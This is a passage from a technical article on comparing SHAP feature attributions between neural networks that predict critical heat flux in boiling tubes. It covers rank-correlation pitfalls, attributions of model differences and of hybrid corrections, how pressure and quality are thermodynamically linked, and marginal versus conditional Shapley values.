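| First and second | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Second and third | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Fourth and fifth | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) points out that Spearman's and Kendall's correlations give a change at the top of a ranking the same weight as a change at the bottom. Swapping two adjacent inputs also has less effect in a longer ranking. With 20 inputs, one such swap lowers Kendall's correlation only from 1 to 0.99.

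Unimportant inputs can inflate the measured agreement between two models. Suppose three of a model's 20 inputs matter and the other 17 do almost nothing. If a second model's ranking reverses the order of those three but keeps the rest in place, only three of the 190 pairs of inputs change order. Kendall's correlation is 0.97 and Spearman's is 0.99, although the most important input differs between the models.

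*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) compares methods for ranking Wikipedia's four million pages by their links. Two of the methods had a Kendall correlation of 0.92, but their top-20 lists had no page in common. One list started with the United States and the United Kingdom, the other with a rural district in Iran. The correlation was still high because the methods agreed almost exactly on 89% of the pages.

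Noise at the bottom of a list can also make agreement look worse than it is. Two other methods in Vigna's comparison shared 18 of their top 20 pages but had a correlation of only 0.75. Similar noise may have lowered the correlations in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), which ranked every word or word fragment in a text by its importance to a language model's prediction. Even two closely related methods, one built on the other, had average Kendall correlations of only 0.39 to 0.55. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop judging explanations by rank correlation.

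One remedy is to leave out inputs that are not near the top of either ranking, as *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) does. Another is to give the top ranks more weight, as Vigna does with a weighted version of Kendall's correlation. *Detect influential points of feature rankings* (2023) also favours weighting, but describes choosing the weights as the difficult part.

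When there are few inputs, top-$k$ overlap can be high even for unrelated rankings. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared explanation methods on a dataset with seven inputs and counted how many of the top five they shared. Two sets of five out of seven must share at least three, so the score can't fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71. The methods agreed somewhat better on this measure than on most of the paper's others, but the high minimum and chance average explain part of that difference.

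In the fibre study, Mahdian and colleagues report an average Spearman correlation of 0.584 between models, which they call moderate agreement, and a top-3 agreement of 0.778. Applying the same check, the expected values would be 0.6 and 0.778 if every model ranked concentration first and ordered the other three inputs at random. So on average, the models agreed on the order of those three inputs no more than chance would predict. Models from the same family agreed more closely, so some pairs from different families must have agreed less than chance.

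With only five CHF inputs, a correlation coefficient adds little. Two random rankings of five inputs have a Kendall correlation of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. An engineer can instead print both rankings with the bar heights, which also show whether two swapped inputs were so close that another training run might reverse their order.

Some researchers compare input rankings for single predictions instead of averages. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares pairs of classifiers that gave the same answers, using rankings of the inputs behind each answer. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5. The rankings can differ because the models had to match only on a yes-or-no answer, so one could give that answer a probability of 51% and the other 99%. Two models that give the same output for every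 possible input have the same marginal Shapley values when these are computed with the same background.

### Identical bars, opposite responses

Even two identical bar charts don't establish that two networks respond to their inputs in the same way. Take two models with inputs $a$ and $b$, which are independent and follow a standard normal distribution:

$$f=2a+b\qquad\qquad g=-2a+b$$

Both inputs average zero, so the formula for linear models from the previous section gives attributions of $2a$ and $b$ for $f$, and $-2a$ and $b$ for $g$. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, so both models have a mean absolute attribution of about 1.60 for $a$ and 0.80 for $b$. Spearman's correlation, Kendall's correlation and every top-$k$ overlap equal 1 for these averages. Yet raising $a$ increases the prediction of $f$ and lowers that of $g$, and their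 predictions have a correlation of −0.6.

Plotting each attribution against the input's value distinguishes the two networks, since the line for $a$ slopes up for $f$ and down for $g$. Averaging the signed attributions does not, because all four averages are zero. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 19 of whom said they would count opposite signs on a top input as a disagreement. One of the measures built from these interviews, sign agreement, is the fraction of the top $k$ inputs that two explanations share with the same sign. For $f$ and $g$, it is one half on any prediction with $k=2$.

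On the tests where both are accurate, two CHF networks can't differ as much as $f$ and $g$ do. But they could agree on the effects of mass flux and quality, which dominate the predictions, and respond in opposite directions to an input with a smaller effect, such as diameter.

### Explaining the difference directly

Additivity offers a better comparison. Suppose that both networks use the same background data and the same rule for missing inputs. For every coalition, the expected value of $f-g$ is then the expected value of $f$ minus that of $g$:

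$$v_{f-g}(S)=v_f(S)-v_g(S)$$

Shapley values are additive, so the attributions follow the same pattern:

$$\phi_j(f-g)=\phi_j(f)-\phi_j(g)$$

This lets us calculate how much two bar charts can hide. For any two numbers $p$ and $q$, the gap between $|p|$ and $|q|$ is at most $|p-q|$, and $|p-q|$ is at most $|p|+|q|$. If we apply this to the two attributions in each test and average over the tests, we get

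$$\bigl|I_j(f)-I_j(g)\bigr|\;\le\;I_j(f-g)\;\le\;I_j(f)+I_j(g)$$

The gap between two bars is therefore only a lower limit on how much the models differ in their use of an input. In the example, the bars allow a mean absolute difference of anywhere from 0 to 3.19 for $a$ and from 0 to 1.60 for $b$. The actual difference is $f-g=4a$, which gives 0 for $b$ and 3.19 for $a$, even though the two models' bars for $a$ are equal.

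For this reason, an engineer who wants to know how two networks differ should explain $f-g$ itself. Here is how that might look for one tube test, with invented attributions in kilowatts per square metre:

| Input | Pure network | Hybrid network | Hybrid minus pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | −100 | +100 | +200 |
| Heated length | −50 | −50 | 0 |
| Pressure | +150 | +150 | 0 |
| Mass flux | +700 | +620 | −80 |
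| Quality | −900 | −900 | 0 |
| Total | −200 | −80 | +120 |

Diameter has the same absolute attribution in both networks and ranks fourth in both, but it ranks first in the last column. If the engineer is worried about moving these networks from tubes to rod bundles, where diameter has a different meaning, diameter is the input to investigate.

The total of +120 is the gap between the two predictions minus the gap between the two baselines. If the pure network predicts 1,800 from a baseline of 2,000, and the hybrid predicts 1,900 from a baseline of 1,980, the hybrid's prediction is 100 higher and its baseline is 20 lower. A constant offset between two networks changes the baselines but not the attributions, so the engineer should report the baselines as well.

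The comparison requires no extra runs of either network. With all 32 coalitions, subtracting $g$'s attributions from $f$'s gives the same result as running Kernel SHAP on $f-g$. With more inputs, this still works if both runs use the same sample of coalitions, because the regression is linear in the coalition values. Separate samples would add noise to the difference. The library's selection of the top ten inputs would also have to be turned off, since it could keep different inputs for each network.

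The engineer has to subtract test by test, before taking absolute values. Both networks' predictions must also be in the same units, which can be logarithmic. The difference between two log predictions is the logarithm of their ratio, so its attributions explain why one network's prediction is, say, 10% higher than the other's. Logarithms may suit CHF better, because researchers usually report errors in percentages and a gap of 100 kilowatts per square metre matters much more when CHF is low.

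Explaining the difference identifies the inputs behind a disagreement, but the engineer still needs measurements to find out which network is right. The averages can also miss a large disagreement that occurs in only a few tests.

### What to compare with a hybrid's correction

By the same additivity, each of the hybrid's attributions has two parts:

$$\phi_j(\text{hybrid})=\phi_j(\text{base})+\phi_j(\text{correction})$$

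Applying Kernel SHAP to only the hybrid's neural network ranks the inputs by their effect on the correction, so the ranking isn't comparable with the pure network's. In their 2025 study of uncertainty, Furlong and colleagues noted that the learned part of a hybrid predicts a different quantity from a pure network, and they based their analysis on the final CHF.

The difference can be extreme. Suppose that mass flux $G$, quality $x$ and diameter $D$ are independent and standardised, and that the models are linear:

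| Model | Formula | Bar for $G$ | Bar for $x$ | Bar for $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure network | $500G-800x+100D$ | 399 | 638 | 80 |
| Base table | $450G-780x$ | 359 | 622 | 0 |
| Correction | $50G-20x+100D$ | 40 | 16 | 80 |
| Hybrid (table plus correction) | $500G-800x+100D$ | 399 | 638 | 80 |

The pure network and the hybrid are the same function, but the ranking for the hybrid's correction is diameter, mass flux, quality, which is the reverse of the pure network's. Someone who compared the two rankings might conclude that the hybrid hardly uses quality, when the table already accounts for most of quality's effect.

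The bars for the table and the correction add up to the hybrid's bars here only because each input shifts both parts in the same direction. If the table's term were $550G$ and the correction's $-50G$, their bars would add up to 479, while the hybrid's bar would still be 399. The analyst therefore has to add the signed attributions for each test before taking absolute values and averaging.

Splitting the hybrid's attributions between the table and the correction is still useful. As Ahmed and Zio describe it, the 2006 lookup table gives CHF as a function of pressure, mass flux and outlet quality. Heated length is not an input to the table, so under the marginal rule its attribution from the table is zero, and its entire attribution in the hybrid comes from the correction. The same is true of diameter, unless the software also adjusts the table's value for tube size.

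Corrections to different base models aren't comparable either. Furlong and colleagues also trained a hybrid on the Bowring correlation, a formula for CHF. On the tube tests, the correlation alone had a mean error of 100.48%, about five times the lookup table's. The two corrections make up for different errors, so an input could rank high in the Bowring correction only because the correlation models its effect badly.

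To compare the correction with the pure network, the engineer can subtract the table from the pure network's prediction. The difference is the correction that the pure network implies, and its attributions are the pure network's attributions minus the table's. In the example, this implied correction is $50G-20x+100D$, the same as the one the hybrid learned.

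## How are pressure and quality tied together?

The linear models used to compare the two networks had independent inputs, so any input could change while the others stayed the same. The real CHF inputs can't vary independently in this way. Experimenters calculate outlet quality instead of measuring it directly, using the network's four other inputs and the heat flux that the network is supposed to predict.

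### The definition of quality

Engineers express the energy in flowing water as specific enthalpy, $h$, in kilojoules per kilogram, which is close to zero for liquid at 0 °C. Heating the water raises its enthalpy to $h_f$, the value for liquid at its boiling point. Turning all of that liquid into steam takes a further amount, the latent heat $h_{fg}$. Equilibrium quality is the enthalpy above $h_f$ as a fraction of the latent heat:

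$$x=\frac{h-h_f(P)}{h_{fg}(P)}$$

A quality of 0 means liquid about to boil, 1 means steam with no liquid, and a negative value means liquid below its boiling point. The formula assumes that liquid and steam are both at the boiling temperature. In a real tube, bubbles can form on the hot wall while the middle of the flow is still too cold to boil, so a flow with negative quality may contain some steam.

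Both $h_f$ and $h_{fg}$ depend on pressure. The table uses values from Harvey's *Thermodynamic Properties of Water* (1998) for water with an enthalpy of 1,800 kJ/kg. The row for 15.5 MPa averages his values for 15.4 and 15.6 MPa.

| Pressure (MPa) | $h_f$ (kJ/kg) | $h_{fg}$ (kJ/kg) | Quality at 1,800 kJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 417.5 | 2,257.4 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 1,267.7 | 1,505.0 | 0.35 |
| 15.5 | 1,629.9 | 966.3 | 0.18 |
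| 20 | 1,827.2 | 585.1 | −0.05 |

The pressures of 7 and 15.5 MPa are typical of the two common types of water-cooled reactor. Water with the same energy per kilogram has twice the quality at 7 MPa as at 15.5 MPa, and at 20 MPa it is still below its boiling point.

Pressure also limits how low quality can go. Liquid at 0 °C has a quality of about −0.18 at atmospheric pressure and about −0.84 at 7 MPa. The lowest quality in the public CHF data is −0.497, which is possible at 7 MPa but not at atmospheric pressure. Kernel SHAP's splicing step can still combine that quality with atmospheric pressure.

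### The heat balance

A second equation ties quality to the heat flux. In a uniformly heated tube, the wall has an area of $\pi DL$ and delivers $q\,\pi DL$ of heat per second. The water flows at $G\,\pi D^2/4$ kilograms per second, and each kilogram gains $h_{\text{out}}-h_{\text{in}}$. In steady operation the two must match, which gives the outlet enthalpy used by Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*:

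$$h_{\text{out}}=h_{\text{in}}+\frac{4qL}{GD}$$

The inlet subcooling, $\Delta h_{\text{in}}=h_f-h_{\text{in}}$, is how far the incoming water is below its boiling point, in energy terms. Each kilogram therefore gains $\Delta h_{\text{in}}$ to reach the boiling point and $x\,h_{fg}$ beyond it. Solving for the heat flux gives

$$q=\frac{GD\,(x\,h_{fg}+\Delta h_{\text{in}})}{4L}$$

This equation is conservation of energy, and it holds at any steady heat flux. It does not describe why boiling fails. But in a CHF test, $q$ is the critical heat flux, so anyone who knows all the quantities on the right can calculate CHF without a model of boiling.

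The specifications for an international CHF modelling exercise, by Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, list outlet quality among the calculated values in the public database. They also print its first five tests, all at 100 kPa in a tube 4 mm wide and 0.396 m long, with an inlet subcooling of 317 kJ/kg. Putting those values and Harvey's latent heat into the equation recovers the measured CHF to within about 2%:

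| Mass flux (kg/m²s) | Quality | CHF from heat balance (kW/m²) | Measured CHF (kW/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.5 | 0.84 | 433 | 442 |
| 142.7 | 0.79 | 757 | 757 |
| 203.9 | 0.70 | 977 | 978 |
| 271.8 | 0.73 | 1,349 | 1,325 |
| 421.3 | 0.62 | 1,826 | 1,798 |

Furlong and colleagues ran a similar check on the whole database before training their networks. They found limited disagreement, which they attributed to measurement error or older steam tables, and trained on qualities recalculated from the heat balance. They also dropped 258 tests with negative inlet subcooling, because those values were probably calculated from other quantities.

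Le Corre and colleagues warn modellers who use quality as an input to leave out at least one other quantity in the heat balance. For the blind test, the organisers withheld the inlet temperature and subcooling along with CHF. Cazzola and colleagues leave inlet temperature and subcooling out of their models for the same reason.

### What each input set tells a network

The inlet set gives a network the inlet subcooling or temperature instead of outlet quality. In *Assessment of Practical Performance Gains in AI-based CHF Prediction*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the set's five inputs as the independent variables of a tube experiment, in which CHF is measured and quality is calculated afterwards. A network trained on this set therefore has no input calculated from the CHF it is meant to predict. According to Furlong and colleagues, however, such a network learns how inlet and outlet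 conditions are related in an isolated, uniformly heated tube. They excluded the inlet set from their rod-bundle tests because water and heat also move between neighbouring channels in a bundle.

The semilocal set of the running example, which Lee and colleagues call exit conditions, leaves one unknown in the heat balance, the inlet subcooling, and that unknown has limits. Water that enters as liquid has a subcooling between zero and roughly $h_f$, so the five inputs alone imply

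$$\frac{GD\,x\,h_{fg}}{4L}\;\le\;q\;\le\;\frac{GD\,(x\,h_{fg}+h_f)}{4L}$$

For the second test in the table, this puts CHF between 643 and 793 kilowatts per square metre. The midpoint, 718, is 5% below the measured value. The range is much wider at high pressure and low quality. At 15.5 MPa and a quality of 0.1, the upper limit is about 18 times the lower one. Knowing the quality therefore narrows down CHF much more in some tests than in others.

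The fully local set also leaves out heated length, so the heat balance has two unknowns and no longer gives a useful range. This may partly explain why the pure network is less accurate without heated length. Furlong and colleagues give a different explanation, that heated length can stand in for what happened to the water upstream. Both explanations could be true, and measuring how much a trained network uses the heat balance takes separate tests.

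The benchmark's organisers, Le Corre and colleagues, wrote in its specifications that the dependence of CHF on heated length seen in the database has no reasonable physical justification in tubes that are long relative to their diameter. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025), which reports the later results, describes a clear correlation without causation. Even so, 34 of the 48 submitted models used exactly the five semilocal inputs. Only one used inlet temperature in place of quality.

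The heat balance also affects comparisons with the lookup table. An engineer can enter the measured outlet quality in the table directly, or start from inlet conditions and search for the heat flux at which the table and the heat balance agree. In the second method, if the table's CHF is too high, the heat balance gives a higher outlet quality. The table usually gives a lower CHF at higher quality, so part of the error cancels. Lee and colleagues note that the errors of the two methods can differ by up to a factor of six.

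Lee and colleagues argue that many studies exaggerate the advantage of networks by giving them inlet or exit conditions while the table gets only local ones. When they gave both the same inputs, the networks' error on randomly selected test data went from several times smaller than the table's to about 30–40% smaller. This is less of a concern when comparing the pure network with the hybrid, since both receive the same five inputs.

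### Why the inputs depend on each other

One source of dependence is the definition of quality, which ties it exactly to pressure and enthalpy in any flow of water. One benchmark model, submitted by the engineering company Edvance, had pressure, quality and outlet enthalpy among its inputs, although pressure and either of the other two determine the third. Training could lead such a model to rely more on quality or more on enthalpy, with little effect on its accuracy.

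Quality depends on the other test conditions through the heat balance. At a given heat flux, each kilogram of fluid gains half as much energy if the mass flux doubles and twice as much if the heated length doubles. Quality therefore tends to be higher in tests with long tubes or low mass flux, although CHF and inlet subcooling also vary and can hide the pattern.

The remaining dependence comes from the experimenters' choice of tests. In the summary by Le Corre and colleagues, 289 tests by Hewitt near atmospheric pressure all have qualities of at least 0.46, while 218 tests by Tong at 5.2 to 13.8 MPa have qualities no higher than 0.50. The rules for including data added a further link by requiring a tube more than 50 times as long as it was wide for tests with positive quality, but only 25 times for tests with negative quality.

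An extreme case comes from experiments on annuli, in which water flows through the gap between two tubes. *Development and Deployment of Hybrid ML Models for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines 577 tests from four sources. Every test with a quality above 0.23 comes from one source, Becker, at pressures of 6.6 to 7.0 MPa. The paper's networks used inlet conditions, but a network trained on quality would have no examples of high quality at any other pressure, so its predictions there would depend on how it extrapolated.

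Lee and colleagues point out that tests from one facility often have identical diameters and lengths, with the same few pressures and mass fluxes repeated in different combinations. When the team held back whole sources instead of random tests, the networks' errors rose sharply, to about the level of the lookup table's. The largest networks lost the most accuracy, and those with around 1,000 parameters did best. Lee and colleagues conclude that large networks memorise the peculiarities of each facility. Extrapolation could also explain some of the increase in error, because a new source may cover conditions that the others don't.

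These sources of dependence apply differently in rod bundles. The definition of quality stays the same. Energy is still conserved, but the simple tube equation fails once channels exchange water and heat. The pattern that comes from the choice of tests may disappear completely, because conditions in a reactor need not match the combinations that laboratories chose for convenience.

### What a linear correlation misses

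Across the public CHF data, pressure and outlet quality have a linear correlation of about −0.46. Squaring this gives 0.21, so a linear fit on pressure accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in quality. Mass flux and quality are more strongly correlated, at −0.63. Analysts could easily treat the link with pressure as minor, especially since they often screen inputs for correlations above some threshold such as 0.8.

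Pressure and quality can be dependent even when their correlation is near zero. Suppose tests at 5, 10 and 15 MPa have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. The correlation is zero because the rise and fall in quality cancel, yet the pressure determines the quality.

Heated length and mass flux are a real example in the CHF data. Their correlation is −0.01, but all the tests in tubes of 7 metres or longer come from one source, Zenkevich's 361 tests from 1971, and their mass fluxes lie between 1,008 and 2,783 kilograms per square metre per second, compared with 8 to 7,964 in the whole database. Knowing that a tube is 10 metres long therefore rules out most of the range of mass flux.

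Correlations between pairs can also miss links among three or more variables. If you flip two fair coins and note whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. Similarly, the heat balance determines outlet quality from pressure, mass flux, diameter, heated length, inlet subcooling and CHF, however weakly quality correlates with each of them.

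### Changing the variables changes the ranking

Because pressure and quality together determine enthalpy, an engineer can describe the same water by pressure and enthalpy or by pressure and quality. The choice can change the attributions, although it does not change the prediction if the software converts correctly.

Suppose an invented predictor, $f=5{,}000-2h$, depends only on outlet enthalpy $h$, and four tests combine pressures of 7 and 15.5 MPa with enthalpies of 1,700 and 1,900 kJ/kg. The four tests also serve as the background data, so the baseline is 1,400. If the inputs are pressure and enthalpy, changing the pressure never changes the output, so the marginal Shapley value of pressure is zero in every test. The value for enthalpy is +200 at 1,700 kJ/kg and −200 at 1,900 kJ/kg.

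The engineer can instead supply pressure and quality, and let the predictor calculate enthalpy as $h_f(P)+x\,h_{fg}(P)$. The four predictions are the same as before, but the attributions are now:

| Pressure (MPa) | Enthalpy (kJ/kg) | Quality | Prediction | Attribution of pressure | Attribution of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,700 | 0.287 | 1,600 | +237 | −37 |
| 7 | 1,900 | 0.420 | 1,200 | +202 | −402 |
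| 15.5 | 1,700 | 0.073 | 1,600 | −247 | +447 |
| 15.5 | 1,900 | 0.280 | 1,200 | −192 | −8 |

The mean absolute SHAP value of pressure rises from 0 to 219, almost level with quality's 224, when quality replaces enthalpy as the other input. Both calculations are correct. When the other input is enthalpy, Kernel SHAP changes the pressure while the energy of the water stays fixed. When it is quality, changing the pressure at fixed quality also changes the energy. At a quality of 0.28, going from 7 to 15.5 MPa raises the energy by about 211 kJ/kg, which lowers the prediction by about 420.

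For small changes in pressure, the chain rule gives the difference between the two descriptions:

$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial P}\right)_{x}=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial P}\right)_{h}+\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right)_{P}\left(\frac{dh_f}{dP}+x\,\frac{dh_{fg}}{dP}\right)$$

The subscripts show which variable stays fixed. From Harvey's values around 7 MPa, the last bracket is about $51.5-64.5x$ kJ/kg per megapascal. It is zero at a quality of about 0.8 and grows as quality falls. Near 0.8, the choice of variables hardly matters for small pressure changes.

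*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves that Shapley values stay the same when an analyst transforms a single input reversibly and adjusts the model to match. The engineer could therefore replace pressure with its logarithm, or with the boiling temperature, which rises steadily with pressure. The result doesn't cover replacing enthalpy with quality, because quality depends on pressure as well as enthalpy. It also applies only to a fixed predictor, and retraining a network on the recoded data would generally produce a different one.

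Choices like these can also be used to mislead. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a way to hide the importance of a protected attribute, such as race or age, by changing how the data represent it, with minimal effect on the predictions. An innocent choice of variables can have a similar effect in a CHF model. One of the Korean entries in the benchmark replaced pressure with the ratio of liquid to steam density, which it used along with two other dimensionless groups and quality, so its bar chart would have no bar for pressure.

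If two networks use different variables for the same information, the engineer should express both networks' inputs in one set of variables before running Kernel SHAP. If one uses enthalpy and the other uses quality, a small function can convert the inputs and then call the network. Comparing an exit-based network with an inlet-based one is harder because exit quality depends on CHF. The function then has to search for the heat flux at which the exit-based network's prediction satisfies the heat balance.

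That conversion also changes how heated length affects the prediction. With inlet conditions fixed, a longer tube puts more heat into each kilogram of water, which raises the outlet quality and usually lowers CHF. Heated length can't affect the prediction in this way if outlet quality is fixed. For the same network, Kernel SHAP could therefore rank heated length near the top when the engineer describes the tests by their inlet conditions and near the bottom when the engineer uses outlet quality instead.

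## What does Kernel SHAP do when inputs depend on each other?

Kernel SHAP normally fills in missing inputs by the marginal rule, so when it explains a test at atmospheric pressure, it may borrow a quality from a test at 7 MPa. The conditional rule would borrow only from tests that match the known values. As integrals, the two value functions differ in one factor:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\int f(x_S,z)\,p(z)\,dz\qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\int f(x_S,z)\,p(z\mid x_S)\,dz$$

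Here $x_S$ holds the known inputs and $z$ stands for values of the missing ones. The marginal rule weights each $z$ by how common it is in all the background data, while the conditional rule uses only how common it is among tests that share the known values.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) point out in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that Kernel SHAP assumes independence only when it fills in the missing inputs from background data. This step breaks the link between the known inputs and the missing ones, but it preserves any dependence among the missing inputs because they all come from the same background row.

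### Water that cannot exist

Suppose the engineer wants to explain a test at 0.1 MPa. The coalition contains pressure but not quality, and the next background row is a high-pressure test with a quality of −0.5. Rearranging the definition of quality gives the enthalpy of the water in each row, $h=h_f(P)+x\,h_{fg}(P)$:

| | Pressure (MPa) | Quality | Enthalpy (kJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test to explain | 0.1 | 0.70 | 1,998 |
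| Background row | 7 | −0.50 | 515 |
| Spliced row | 0.1 | −0.50 | −711 |

The background row describes ordinary liquid water at about 120 °C. The spliced row describes liquid water at −711 kJ/kg, far below freezing. Even ice at absolute zero has about −632 kJ/kg on this scale, so water can't be in this state. The network still returns a CHF for the row, and Kernel SHAP averages that number with the others.

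The definition of quality rules out such splices only at low pressure, because above roughly 2.2 MPa even the lowest quality in the public data corresponds to liquid above freezing. But the heat balance rules out other combinations. For example, a tube might be 10 metres long and 8 mm wide, at 7 MPa, with a mass flux of 500 kg/m²s and an outlet quality of −0.1. Even if the water enters at 0 °C, any heat flux above about 112 kilowatts per square metre would raise the outlet quality above −0.1. CHF at that pressure is normally thousands of kilowatts per square metre when the water leaves as liquid, so no CHF test could end with these five values. This kind of impossible input is harder to spot than water below absolute zero, because each value is unremarkable by itself.

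### Agreeing on every real test

The training data contain no physically impossible inputs, so they don't determine what a network outputs on such inputs. Two networks can therefore match on every real test and still get different attributions.

Suppose the data contain only two kinds of test, equally common. One is at 0.1 MPa with a quality of 0.5 and has a CHF of 1,000. The other is at 7 MPa with a quality of −0.5 and has a CHF of 4,000. Networks A and B both predict these values exactly. Splicing produces two more combinations:

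- At 7 MPa and a quality of 0.5, both networks output 2,000. This is an ordinary condition that happens to be missing from the data.
- At 0.1 MPa and a quality of −0.5, which is impossible, network A outputs 3,000 and network B outputs 1,000.

For the test at 0.1 MPa, the baseline is 2,500 and the prediction is 1,000, so the attributions must add up to −1,500.

| | Attribution of pressure | Attribution of quality |
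|---|---|---|
| Network A, marginal | −500 | −1,000 |
| Network B, marginal | −1,000 | −500 |
| Either network, conditional | −750 | −750 |

The attributions for the other test have the same sizes and opposite signs. A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values would therefore put quality first for network A and pressure first for network B, even though the networks differ only in their output for physically impossible states of water.

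Under the conditional rule, knowing either input is enough to identify the test, so the two inputs share the credit equally in both networks. More generally, exact conditional values depend only on a network's outputs for conditions that occur in the data, so two networks that agree on those conditions get the same conditional attributions.

However, the conditional rule also ignores what the networks output at 7 MPa and a quality of 0.5, a condition that is absent from the data but that a reactor could well reach. If networks A and B disagreed there, the engineer would want to know, but the conditional attributions would still be identical. The marginal rule does respond to how the networks behave in such conditions, but it mixes this with how they behave in impossible ones.

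*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that any dependence between the known and missing inputs, however weak, makes spliced rows follow a different distribution from real data. But when the dependence is weak, the only difference may be that some rare combinations appear a little too often.

### Two inputs with a correlation

A linear model makes it possible to calculate exactly how far the two versions diverge. Let $f=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, where the inputs are Gaussian, have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of $r$. Someone who learns $x_1$ should then expect the other input to be $r x_1$, and the other way round. The values of the four coalitions are:

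| Known inputs | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0$ | $0$ |
| $x_1$ | $b_1x_1$ | $b_1x_1+b_2\,r x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $b_2x_2$ | $b_2x_2+b_1\,r x_2$ |
| Both | $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ | $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ |

The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of its effect when it comes first and its effect when it comes second. Under the marginal rule both effects equal $b_1x_1$, so the correlation drops out and $\phi_1=b_1x_1$. Under the conditional rule,

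$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl(b_1x_1+b_2\,r x_1\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(b_1x_1-b_1\,r x_2\bigr)=b_1x_1+\frac r2\,(b_2x_1-b_1x_2)$$

The attribution of $x_2$ is $b_2x_2$ minus the same correction, so the total doesn't change. With coefficients of 2 and 3 and both inputs equal to 1, the marginal attributions are 2 and 3 at any correlation. The conditional attributions both approach 2.5 as $r$ approaches 1.

More surprisingly, the conditional rule gives credit to an input that the model doesn't use. If $b_1=1$, $b_2=0$ and $r=0.8$, then $f=x_1$, and the conditional attributions are $x_1-0.4x_2$ for the first input and $0.4x_2$ for the second. The mean absolute SHAP value over the data is 0.32 for the unused input and 0.58 for the input that completely determines the output. Under the marginal rule, the unused input gets exactly zero.

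The credit for an unused input also depends on the dataset. It is $(r/2)x_2$, so it changes sign if $r$ does. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* proves more generally that the sign can reverse between two valid datasets while the model stays the same. In the public CHF data, mass flux and quality are negatively correlated. If a linear network used only quality, and its predicted CHF fell as quality rose, mass flux would get a positive conditional attribution in tests with high flow. If the correlation were positive in another set of tests, mass flux would get a negative attribution at high flow for the same network.

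### Nearly the same predictions, opposite rankings

Now compare two models, $f=x_1$ and $g=x_2$, when the inputs have a correlation of 0.99. Their predictions differ by 0.11 on average, while a typical prediction has a size of 0.80. Someone who only looked at errors would have trouble telling the models apart. Their mean absolute SHAP values are:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f$, marginal | 0.80 | 0 |
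| $g$, marginal | 0 | 0.80 |
| $f$, conditional | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| $g$, conditional | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The two models rank the inputs in opposite orders under both the marginal and conditional rules, so a rank correlation would equal −1 in both cases. Only the bar heights show the difference in size between these reversals. The marginal bars show the largest possible contrast, while the conditional bars nearly tie within each model, so the conditional reversal is trivial.

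Explaining the difference $f-g$ directly, as recommended earlier, still requires choosing between marginal and conditional attributions. The marginal attributions of the difference are $x_1$ and $-x_2$, each with a mean absolute value of 0.80. This is about seven times the average gap between the predictions, because the two attributions almost cancel in every real case. The conditional attributions have a mean absolute value of only 0.06 each.

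Which result is more useful depends on whether new data keep the correlation of 0.99. As long as they do, it hardly matters which model the engineer uses, and the conditional numbers reflect that. If the correlation breaks down, the models can disagree badly. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, for example, one predicts 1 and the other −1. The marginal numbers indicate this risk, but not whether such a combination will ever occur.

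Marginal Shapley values therefore describe how a network's output changes when someone enters different numbers, while conditional Shapley values describe how someone's expectation of the output should change as they learn a real test's inputs one by one.

### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the original theory of SHAP was wrong to start from conditional expectations. In their view, the marginal version, which Kernel SHAP uses as an approximation, is what the method should compute. They wrote the paper partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve that approximation.

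Their argument distinguishes a property of the real object from the number entered in the model. In a boiling tube, an engineer can't change the pressure and expect the outlet quality to stay the same. But the engineer can type a different pressure into the network and leave the other four inputs unchanged. These inputs cause the network's output, whatever the causal relations in the tube. Setting some of them by hand breaks their link to the rest, so the correct average over the rest is the marginal one. This requires no knowledge of the physics, and for the same reason the result describes the network rather than the tube.

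Janzing and colleagues think the main defect of the conditional version is that it gives credit to inputs the model doesn't use. In their example, two yes-or-no inputs always have the same value, and the model copies the first. The conditional version splits the credit equally between them.

They also ran experiments on linear models, taking an input's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. Kernel SHAP came much closer to this than a conditional method did, on both simulated and smartphone sensor data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their formula for the true contribution is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The experiments confirm that the marginal and conditional versions differ, but they can't establish which one should count as the true contribution.

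### The case for conditional values

Aas and colleagues start from the idea that the value function should represent what one can say about a prediction when only some inputs are known. If an engineer knows that a test ran at atmospheric pressure, a sensible guess at the network's output takes into account that the quality can't be −0.5. The conditional expectation does this and has the smallest expected squared error of any guess, whereas an average that includes water at −711 kJ/kg is a poor guess.

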